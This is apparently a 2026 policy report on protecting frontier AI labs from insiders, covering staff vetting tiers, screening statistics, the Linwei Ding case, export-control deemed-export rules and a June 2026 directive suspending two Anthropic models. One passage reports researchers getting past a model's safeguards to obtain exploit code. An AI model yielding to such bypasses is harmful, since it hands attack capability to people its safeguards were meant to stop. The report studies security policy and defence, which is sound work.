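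In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, such as isolated test environments and limits on network and tool access, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them.

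OpenAI took these steps based on preliminary tests, before it had formally classified the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra confirms that the model reached the critical level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tightened internal use because a model had become more capable, much as Stix and colleagues recommend. But the measures it announced apply to activities and computer systems, not to individual employees. A team could resume its work with Astra once its set-up met the security requirements, whether or not every member needed the model. Under the narrowing rule, OpenAI would also have reconsidered each person's access.

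Anthropic's reduction in standing access, announced the same month, did apply to individual accounts, but the company did not explain how it chose which ones to cut.

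## Vetting and clearance of staff

Someone who needs a model for their work may still be the wrong person to trust with it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the news did not surprise a number of former employees, and some staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A lab also has to vet some people who never use its models, since anyone who can enter a sensitive meeting room could leave a recording device there.

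### Five sensitivity levels

The most detailed public plan for vetting AI staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top grade on a scale that RAND researchers devised for the protection of model weights. The plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out what a lab would need to plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, and no lab has to follow it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

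The draft contains three personnel controls. The first, PS-2, requires the lab to give every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and the infrastructure that secures them. The lab reviews these levels every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. US agencies similarly decide how deeply to vet someone based partly on how much damage a person in that position could do, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a government guide to personnel vetting.

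PS-3 requires the lab to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them at intervals. PS-6 requires them to sign agreements, which are stricter at higher levels. A related control, PM-12, covers monitoring.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
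| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier than SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Heavier than SenL-3 | Also acknowledging two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Same as SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their activity on compartmented systems | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

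The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for clearance applicants, runs to more than a hundred pages and asks about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. A lab can ask many of the same questions but can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

Reporting obligations are useful partly because they make hiding ambiguous behaviour a clear breach. An engineer may have good reasons for spending a month abroad or joining a start-up's board. But if the engineer has agreed to report such things and hides them, the lab has grounds to suspend access without first proving theft.

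A lab can't run the system from the standard alone, because the standard leaves two sets of rules to a separate document, the task force's *Sensitivity Levels Framework* of November 2025. These are the criteria for passing or failing someone and the rules for people who start work before their vetting is complete.

The rescreening intervals are oddly close together. The person who guards the weights would repeat screening only five months sooner than someone in an ordinary office job, so most of the extra protection at the top has to come from the interviews and the monitoring.

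The rule on room access may be harder to follow. Only people with SenL-5 may enter "Red Zones" without an escort. These are hardened rooms that contain all the equipment with a network path to protected models. Even a SenL-4 holder needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time. The standard also puts every point of access to the protected network inside these rooms, so researchers would have to do much of their daily work there. A lab would then have to put many researchers through its most intrusive vetting or pay for many escorts, although the standard describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of weights.

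### A lighter scheme

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, would require much less of most employees. It is mainly about foreign employees and export controls (the laws on sending sensitive technology abroad), but its three steps could apply to anyone.

Most staff would face only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a search for their name on government lists of restricted people and organisations. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. This test comes from US arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

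The few people who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by criteria adapted from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the guidelines that US agencies use to decide on clearances. SEAD-4's 13 headings include foreign influence, foreign preference, financial problems, drug use and past handling of protected information. Each heading lists facts that count against a person and facts that can outweigh them. For instance, large debts count much less against an applicant if they come from a divorce or a medical emergency and the applicant is paying them off. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

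A lab that uses SEAD-4 gets a tested set of questions and has to record the reasons for its decisions. But SEAD-4 was designed to protect government secrets, and it has no heading for some motives that matter at an AI company. For example, a researcher with no debts or foreign ties might leak weights or sabotage training on principle because they think the company is reckless.

The two schemes disagree most about ordinary staff. Thiergart and colleagues want even SenL-1 employees to complete the long form, while Just Security would require only a quick search. The lighter approach seems better for a salesperson with no access to unreleased models, because the form collects a lot of private information that a thief could use for blackmail. Collecting it from everyone also makes a lab a more attractive target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation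 records of more than 20 million people.

But Just Security's middle group could become very large. At a company like Anthropic, where staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily, it would probably include most engineers, and many of them would have contacts to explain. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. A researcher who visits her parents in China every year meets two parts of the contacts test without having done anything wrong.

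### Why most flagged people are innocent

Malicious insiders are rare, so even a fairly accurate screen can flag far more innocent people than malicious ones. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, including 2 malicious insiders, and its screen flags 80% of malicious insiders and 5% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 1.6 malicious insiders and about 100 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 63 would be malicious.

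Passing the screen lowers the chance that a given employee is an insider from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. But if the screen's chance of catching one of the two insiders doesn't depend on whether it catches the other, there is a 36% chance that it misses at least one, and one may be enough for the lab to lose the weights.

The lab can do better by checking the flagged people again. If an interview has the same error rates as the first screen and makes its mistakes independently, about 1.3 insiders and 5 innocent people remain flagged, so about one in five is an insider. But the lab catches fewer insiders overall. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the interviewer will probably worry about the same foreign relatives who triggered the first flag.

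The arithmetic also supports matching the vetting to the access. Suppose that one of the two insiders is among 100 people who can copy the weights. Screening only that group has an 80% chance of finding the insider and wrongly flags about 5 people. The lab can spend weeks on each of those 5, and the possible harm justifies it. It could not do the same for 100 people flagged across the company, and after repeated false alarms managers would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

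The 80% and 5% figures are invented. No lab knows the real rates for its own screen, because it would need many known insiders to measure them.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Academies made a similar calculation about lie detectors. They imagined 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, the same proportion as in the lab above, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than they thought screening could achieve. If the test were set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If it were set to fail fewer innocent people, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

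Among 2,000 staff, the stricter setting would flag about 320 innocent people, more than three times as many as the invented screen. The polygraph may still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but passing it is weak evidence of innocence. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

### What checks could have caught Linwei Ding

Screening at hiring also cannot catch changes in people afterwards. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. He took more than 1,000 files over about a year. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

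Prosecutors alleged no wrongdoing by Ding before 2022. A check in 2019 could have revealed a false degree, a criminal record or a hidden employer, but nothing public suggests that he had any of these. A review of his contacts might have revealed his ties to China, where he was a citizen. Many honest colleagues had similar ties, so these alone would have given Google little reason to reject him.

The signs that set Ding apart came later. In June 2022, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. From October 2022 he spent about five months in China, where he helped raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing. The following month, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work in the United States.

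Checks during employment could have picked up several of these signs. A rule on second jobs, like the one that starts at SenL-3, would have forced Ding to report the offer or conceal it. A rule on travel would have raised questions about the five months. Anyone comparing his badge records with his login locations could have noticed that he seemed to be in two countries at once. By the time Google learned of his company in late December 2023, he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

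Periodic rescreening might have missed Ding, because the main copying lasted slightly less than a year. A person who passed screening in April 2022 could have taken everything before the next round, even on the 13-month schedule for SenL-5. His case also shows why a lab shouldn't assign levels only by access to models, since he took chip and software designs, not weights. Just Security's article describes source code as sensitive, but its three steps cover people who query, test or control models, so someone in his job could have received only the list search.

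### What a government clearance adds

A government can find out far more about an applicant than a company can. It can search criminal and intelligence files, including reports that a foreign agency has been in touch with the applicant. Its investigators interview neighbours and former colleagues. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's form usually risks only the job.

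The government can also require a polygraph for some posts. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that security officers have suggested financial checks and polygraphs for AI staff. But a 1988 US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen employees. Given the National Academies' figures, labs may not lose much by this.

Continuing checks are probably the more valuable addition. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. They now run automated checks of criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment, so they can learn of an arrest within days. The *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), a US government review of these reforms, states that these checks now cover the whole national-security workforce.

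A company can't issue a security clearance, because a clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that US agencies make this decision separately from deciding whether someone is suitable for a government job. A company can sponsor its employees for clearance only if it has a government contract that requires access to classified information. The weights of a commercial model normally belong to the company and are not classified. An employee therefore can't get a clearance just for guarding them, though an engineer who installs the lab's model on a military network can get one.

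Labs can hire people who already have a clearance. Huxiu reports that OpenAI asks for one in its advertisement for a senior security investigator. But this works for only a few posts, and the government generally stops monitoring a person when they leave the position that required the clearance.

### Models for sharing the work

The FBI already checks some private employees who never see a classified document. Since 2002, anyone in the United States who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins has had to pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI compares the applicant's fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration and intelligence records. The law bars certain people, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime and, in most cases, anyone an agency reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years.

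This assessment is much narrower than a clearance investigation because it checks for specific disqualifying facts and doesn't judge general character. Laboratories must therefore do their own assessment of each worker's suitability before and during access to the most dangerous biological agents, and give colleagues a way to report concerns. The government added this rule in 2012, after the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001.

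An AI lab could use the same system, with the FBI searching files the lab can't see and returning a yes or no, and the lab watching for changes in staff behaviour. Congress would probably have to authorise this, as it did for pathogens. The check would suit a small group, such as the custodians of model weights, better than thousands of engineers.

Britain divides the work similarly for defence contractors. Under the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), a state agency vets staff and the contractor provides "aftercare", meaning continued support and supervision of the people it has sponsored. The contractor's duty extends to workers in its supply chain. This wider duty would matter for AI labs, given Anthropic's trouble with contractors vetted by outside vendors. Thiergart and colleagues also want sensitivity levels for the staff of outside developers.

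### California's disclosure rules

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) limits secret checks on job applicants. If an employer hires another firm to investigate a person's character, reputation or way of life, the employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

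These rules are awkward for a lab looking for spies. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." A real agent who reads the assessment learns what the lab knows and how it found out. Lyons argued that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

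The right to a copy also protects innocent people, who make up about 98% of those flagged in the example above. An investigator may confuse two people with the same name, or mistake a cousin's employer for the applicant's. Someone who can read the report can correct it. An exception in ICRAA helps with continuing checks by waiving the advance notice when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of misconduct. The law therefore hinders routine checks more than the investigation of someone like Ding.

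Just Security proposes that Congress override ICRAA's procedures, and similar state laws, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. If Congress does this, it should probably give applicants some other way to challenge a refusal, such as an appeal to a reviewer who can see the secret evidence. Applicants for government clearances already get a statement of reasons, as far as national security allows, and can appeal.

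### Washington's offer

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It requires the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, and gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to do so. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence and joint testing of defences. The agencies could therefore meet the deadline without vetting anybody, and no company has a right to help with vetting.

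Just Security sees this as a way around the California problem. The government would keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about each person's access. The lab would benefit from the information without seeing it, and would have no report to hand over. But neither the lab nor the employee could easily tell whether a refusal rested on solid evidence or on a mistake.

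No agency or lab appears to have announced a vetting service since the deadline. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Meanwhile, the labs are hiring their own counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu reports 22 such hires at OpenAI this year, up from nine last year. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Investigators can follow up warning signs after an employee is hired, which is where Google was weakest in the Ding case.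 The hiring figures don't show how many ordinary employees are vetted, or what would make them fail.

These investigators may also have little power over executives. Huxiu reports that corporate security teams lack a veto and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk that a foreign service has compromised an executive. The article doesn't clearly source that figure, but the weakness is plausible because few security officers would want to investigate the person who sets their budget.

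### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. They call the five levels the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but they list the adequacy of such vetting first among the draft's open questions. Labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to reach the protection the standard aims for. The draft partly makes up for the limits of private vetting by applying the two-person rule to operations on the weights, with at least one SenL-5 custodian taking part.

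The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working revision of the same control, describes two ways to vet staff. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, though it may need new legal authority. The other is the SenL system, which a lab can start without the government but which would be much better with government information. The revision calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

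Other security specialists also want the state involved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its five parts. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed experts from industry, government and civil society. They include vetting for access to sensitive AI among the matters on which labs and government should cooperate. Vetting was not among the experts' ten most important priorities, although public-private partnerships in general ranked sixth.

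Handing the decision to the government has drawbacks. Clearance investigations can take many months, while models change every few weeks. An agency that decides who may work on frontier AI can also exclude people for their opinions. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, and the Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. A government check for specific disqualifying facts, like the one for pathogen workers, would leave less room for such exclusions than a full judgement of character.

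Private vetting would still help against less capable attackers, and labs have much to improve in defending against them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of RAND's five security levels. A criminal group or a small competitor is unlikely to spend years preparing a recruit with a clean record, so references, interviews and rules on outside jobs have a fair chance of exposing its agent. A major intelligence service can do that preparation, or it can later pressure an employee who was honest when the lab hired them.

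The draft also leaves open how a lab should screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Their records may be in countries where US investigators can't check them, or where the government would give its own agent a clean file.

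## Nationality as a condition of access

Under US export law, a person's nationality sometimes determines whether they may use a model, regardless of what a lab's vetting finds. The law covers information shared in conversation or shown on a screen inside the United States, as well as goods that cross a border. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to two of Anthropic's models, and the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

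### The deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it, which lawyers call a deemed export. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

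Suppose Lin, a Chinese citizen, lives in San Francisco on a temporary work visa and works for a lab that designs its own chips. A colleague opens the design files for a controlled chip and talks her through them. In law, the lab has exported the files to China even though they never left the building, because BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* counts both inspection and conversation as a release. If sending the files to China would require a licence, the lab needs one before the colleague shows them to Lin.

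A release to a foreign person counts as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain and then comes to the United States. Any release to that person counts as an export to Britain.

The rule does not apply to US permanent residents (green card holders), refugees or people granted asylum. If Lin got a green card, her colleague could show her the files without a licence, even though she would still be a Chinese citizen with the same family and friends.

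The EAR does not regulate hiring, so the lab may employ Lin. It may also show her published information and the results of research intended for publication. According to University of Pittsburgh guidance, a foreign person like Lin may operate a controlled item in the United States without a licence, but may need one to see the technology or source code behind it.

Asking a model questions seems closer to operating a machine than to reading its blueprints. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that remote access was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.

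### Why a model is harder to classify than a file

A specialist needs to give a chip design an export classification number only once, because the file's contents don't change, and can then put it in a folder that Lin can't open. A model's answers depend on what someone asks, so nobody can classify them before the model writes them. The model that drafts Lin's emails might also explain how to make a controlled item. Just Security argues that some answers count as controlled technology, which means someone has to judge them one exchange at a time.

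Judging whether an answer is controlled is difficult even after the model has produced it. Controls don't apply to an answer that only repeats published material, so the lab has to find out whether the information is public, and a model's account of its sources is often unreliable.

The lab may also be unsure which law applies. Technical data about weapons falls under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer born a Chinese citizen who later became Canadian counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. This can rule out access to the data, because US policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals.

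Files usually reach people because a colleague decides to share them, but Lin could get a controlled answer from a model while working alone. The regulation on releases covers anyone who causes a release "to yourself or another person", so she might need authorisation for a release caused by her own question. She also might not know which model she was using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees can reach a restricted model through internal tools or agents that pass their requests to it.

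The problem is worse inside a lab, where models often refuse fewer requests. Some employees also try to get controlled information from a model on purpose, for instance to test whether it can help make chemical weapons.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. As with version 5.1, the two were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had looser safeguards, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

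At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must get a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere. He included deemed exports, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* confirmed that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees".

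Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models. Willison (2026), who had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. If the report is right, either the 90 minutes didn't start when the letter arrived or Anthropic missed the deadline.

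#### The government's reasons

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic later said the claim came from a report by Amazon researchers and concerned Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same code. The White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by thezvi, said instead that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

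Neither version explains why nationality mattered, since a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that another motive was suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That motive would fit an export control better, but the claim comes from one anonymous source.

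#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one this broad.

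Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated access to a model as an export, and Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for barring a British engineer in California. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

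#### Who lost access

News reports disagree about whom the order covered. Albergotti wrote that it limited the models to US citizens, and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* referred to US nationals. The letter is a better guide. It uses "foreign person", a term defined in export law that does not include green-card holders or refugees. Under that wording, a Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using the models, but a British citizen on a work visa could not. The distinction made no difference to customers, because they all lost access.

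Much less is known about what happened inside Anthropic. Just Security reports that the suspension kept foreign employees from using either model. Anthropic wrote that it had suspended access "for all users", but did not say whether this included its American staff, how many foreign employees lost access, or what work they put aside.

The company could have sorted its staff by legal status much more easily than it could sort its customers, because US employers must check that everyone they hire may work in the country. Whether it did so is not public. NDTV mostly describes confusion inside the company, where managers changed their explanation several times and many employees still did not understand, nearly a week later, why the government had acted.

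#### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to lift the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

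The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 had always been limited to selected partners, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access beyond the first approved group.

Some reports give other dates. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects its earlier claim that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. Mayer Brown puts the second letter one week after the first, although the dates it gives are two weeks apart. Fortune (2026) says the suspension lasted two weeks, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

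In return, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government more early access to new models. None of the measures it announced involved checking anyone's nationality. The department may therefore have used the nationality rule mainly because it was the quickest legal way to get a model withdrawn.

### Technology control plans

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades, usually with a technology control plan (TCP), which is a set of written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan. The table gives examples of each element at a chip maker and ways a lab could adapt it. In the last column, the logging of questions and answers and the graded checks on staff are proposals from Just Security, and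 the other entries are illustrations.

| Element | At a chip maker | At a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior manager signs the plan and answers for breaches | The manager can also stop a model test that might produce controlled answers |
| Physical security | Locks, badges and escorts keep people away from controlled equipment | The same for weights and hardware, but locks don't stop a model's answers from reaching a laptop |
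| Information security | Controlled files sit in restricted folders, and logs record who opened them | Logs also record what people asked the model and what it answered |
| Personnel screening | Checks of immigration status and government lists | Deeper checks for staff who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities |
| Training | Staff learn which files they may share, and with whom | Staff also learn what kinds of question could produce a controlled answer, and whom to tell if one does |
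| Self-evaluation | Auditors compare file and badge records with the list of authorised people | Auditors also sample answers and check which model each internal tool uses |

Information security changes the most. Restricting a folder prevents a release that a log would only help the lab find later. Just Security still favours logs, since they deter misuse and give the lab the records it needs if it has to report a violation. To prevent releases, a lab must also keep some people out of the tests most likely to cause them.

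A plan doesn't replace a licence, so if Lin's job requires the chip designs, the lab has to apply for one, following BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). Each application covers one person. The lab sends her passport, visa and work permit, a copy of its TCP, and a résumé that lists any military service and explains every gap. It must also describe what she will do with the technology, and BIS does not accept "for research purposes" as an answer.

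BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people and the employer accepts the conditions. Lin would have to promise in writing not to pass the technology on without authorisation. The lab would report on her status every year, and the licence would lapse if her visa lapsed. An earlier version of the rules, BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, limited each release to "the minimum needed" for the job, which is close to the principle of least privilege.

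This procedure suits a chip factory better than a lab. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives, and by then the lab may have moved on to another model. The application must also identify the technology by its classification number, but Lutnick's letter identified no controlled item that the two models were needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary category, 0Y521, so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

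Under a well-designed plan, few people would need a licence. The EAR lets companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without one, but has no comparable exception for China. ITAR licences are not available for Chinese nationals, so Just Security recommends keeping these employees out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests. They could otherwise use the model as their colleagues do.

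### Nationality or conduct

A lab has to follow the nationality rules wherever the law requires a licence. It is harder to say whether nationality should also decide who may use models that the law doesn't control.

Nationality is hard to dispute, and a lab can check it from a passport in minutes. A review of someone's foreign contacts takes much longer and relies partly on what they choose to reveal. Some governments can also pressure their citizens abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who still live in China. Even a researcher with a perfect record could give in to such a threat, and no review of past conduct would predict it.

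These arguments are strongest for nationals of a few hostile states and for the few jobs that involve copying weights. They do little to justify the June directive, which covered people from allied countries and a model that had been on general sale for three days.

A nationality rule also misses many of the people it is meant to catch. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, was American. With a green card, Lin would no longer be subject to the deemed-export rule, but the Chinese authorities could still put pressure on her through her parents.

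The larger objection is the loss of talent. In July 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of people who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. Just Security, which cites these figures, notes that labs don't publish their own.

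The figures don't show how many people a nationality rule would exclude. Someone who studied in Beijing may now be a US citizen, and many foreign-born researchers have green cards. A rule limited to "foreign persons" would therefore exclude far fewer than 70%, though it might still exclude people whose knowledge of a model would be hard for the lab to replace quickly.

People excluded because of their nationality would probably find work elsewhere, and the main alternative is China, which recruits AI researchers through state programmes. A commentator quoted by thezvi compared the June order to the United States' 1955 deportation to China of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who later led the Chinese missile programme. One case is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. But a lab can't make departing staff forget its training methods, so excluding people to protect secrets could spread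 those secrets.

Other labs took the threat seriously. An OpenAI researcher warned publicly that colleagues on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months, and be unable to do their jobs, unless the policy changed. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, an OpenAI executive told staff in a message that the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere.

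Just Security favors basing access on a person's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows it. This is fairer to a researcher from China with no worrying ties, and it can catch an American who has them. It is also more intrusive, and if a reviewer treats every visit to parents in Shanghai as a warning sign, it has the same effect as a nationality rule. Nationality seems a poor reason to refuse access to most staff, but it is a fair reason to look more closely at the foreign ties of the few who could copy weights, as long as the lab then bases its decision on what it finds.

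The government has considered going much further. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that before President Trump signed his June executive order on AI, officials suggested barring foreign employees from accessing frontier models at all US labs. The industry objected, and the order did not include the ban.

In July, Just Security called on the government to publish a clear framework for sensitive foreign access, based on TCPs and on the vetting partnerships promised in NSPM-11. At that point labs' only guidance was directives to individual companies. The June settlement applied to two models, and Lutnick had reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. To avoid shutting a model off for everyone after the next such directive, a lab needs to know in advance which of its users and employees are foreign persons, and which of its tools and agents give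 them access.

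## How systems enforce the limits

Software has to enforce a lab's decisions about need, trust and nationality each time someone tries to use a model. The check takes a fraction of a second, with no manager there to use judgement, so the lab has to turn its usage policy into rules that a computer can apply to facts it already has, such as which project a person works on and which laptop they are using.

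### One request, step by step

Tomas, the fictional tester who took over Mara's study of questions from hospital laboratories, has approval to use the helpful-only model. He sends it a question.

The system first checks that the user is Tomas. He enters a password and touches a hardware security key, a small device, so a thief could not log in with his password alone. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that the system require the key again for more dangerous actions, such as opening the weights, whenever about a minute has passed since the last check.

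Next, the system looks up Tomas's role, which is safety evaluator. It then collects other facts about him and his request, called attributes. His clearance comes from the personnel system, his project from a project register and the state of his laptop from an inventory of company devices. Finally, it applies this rule:

Allow a question to the helpful-only model only if

- the person's role is safety evaluator
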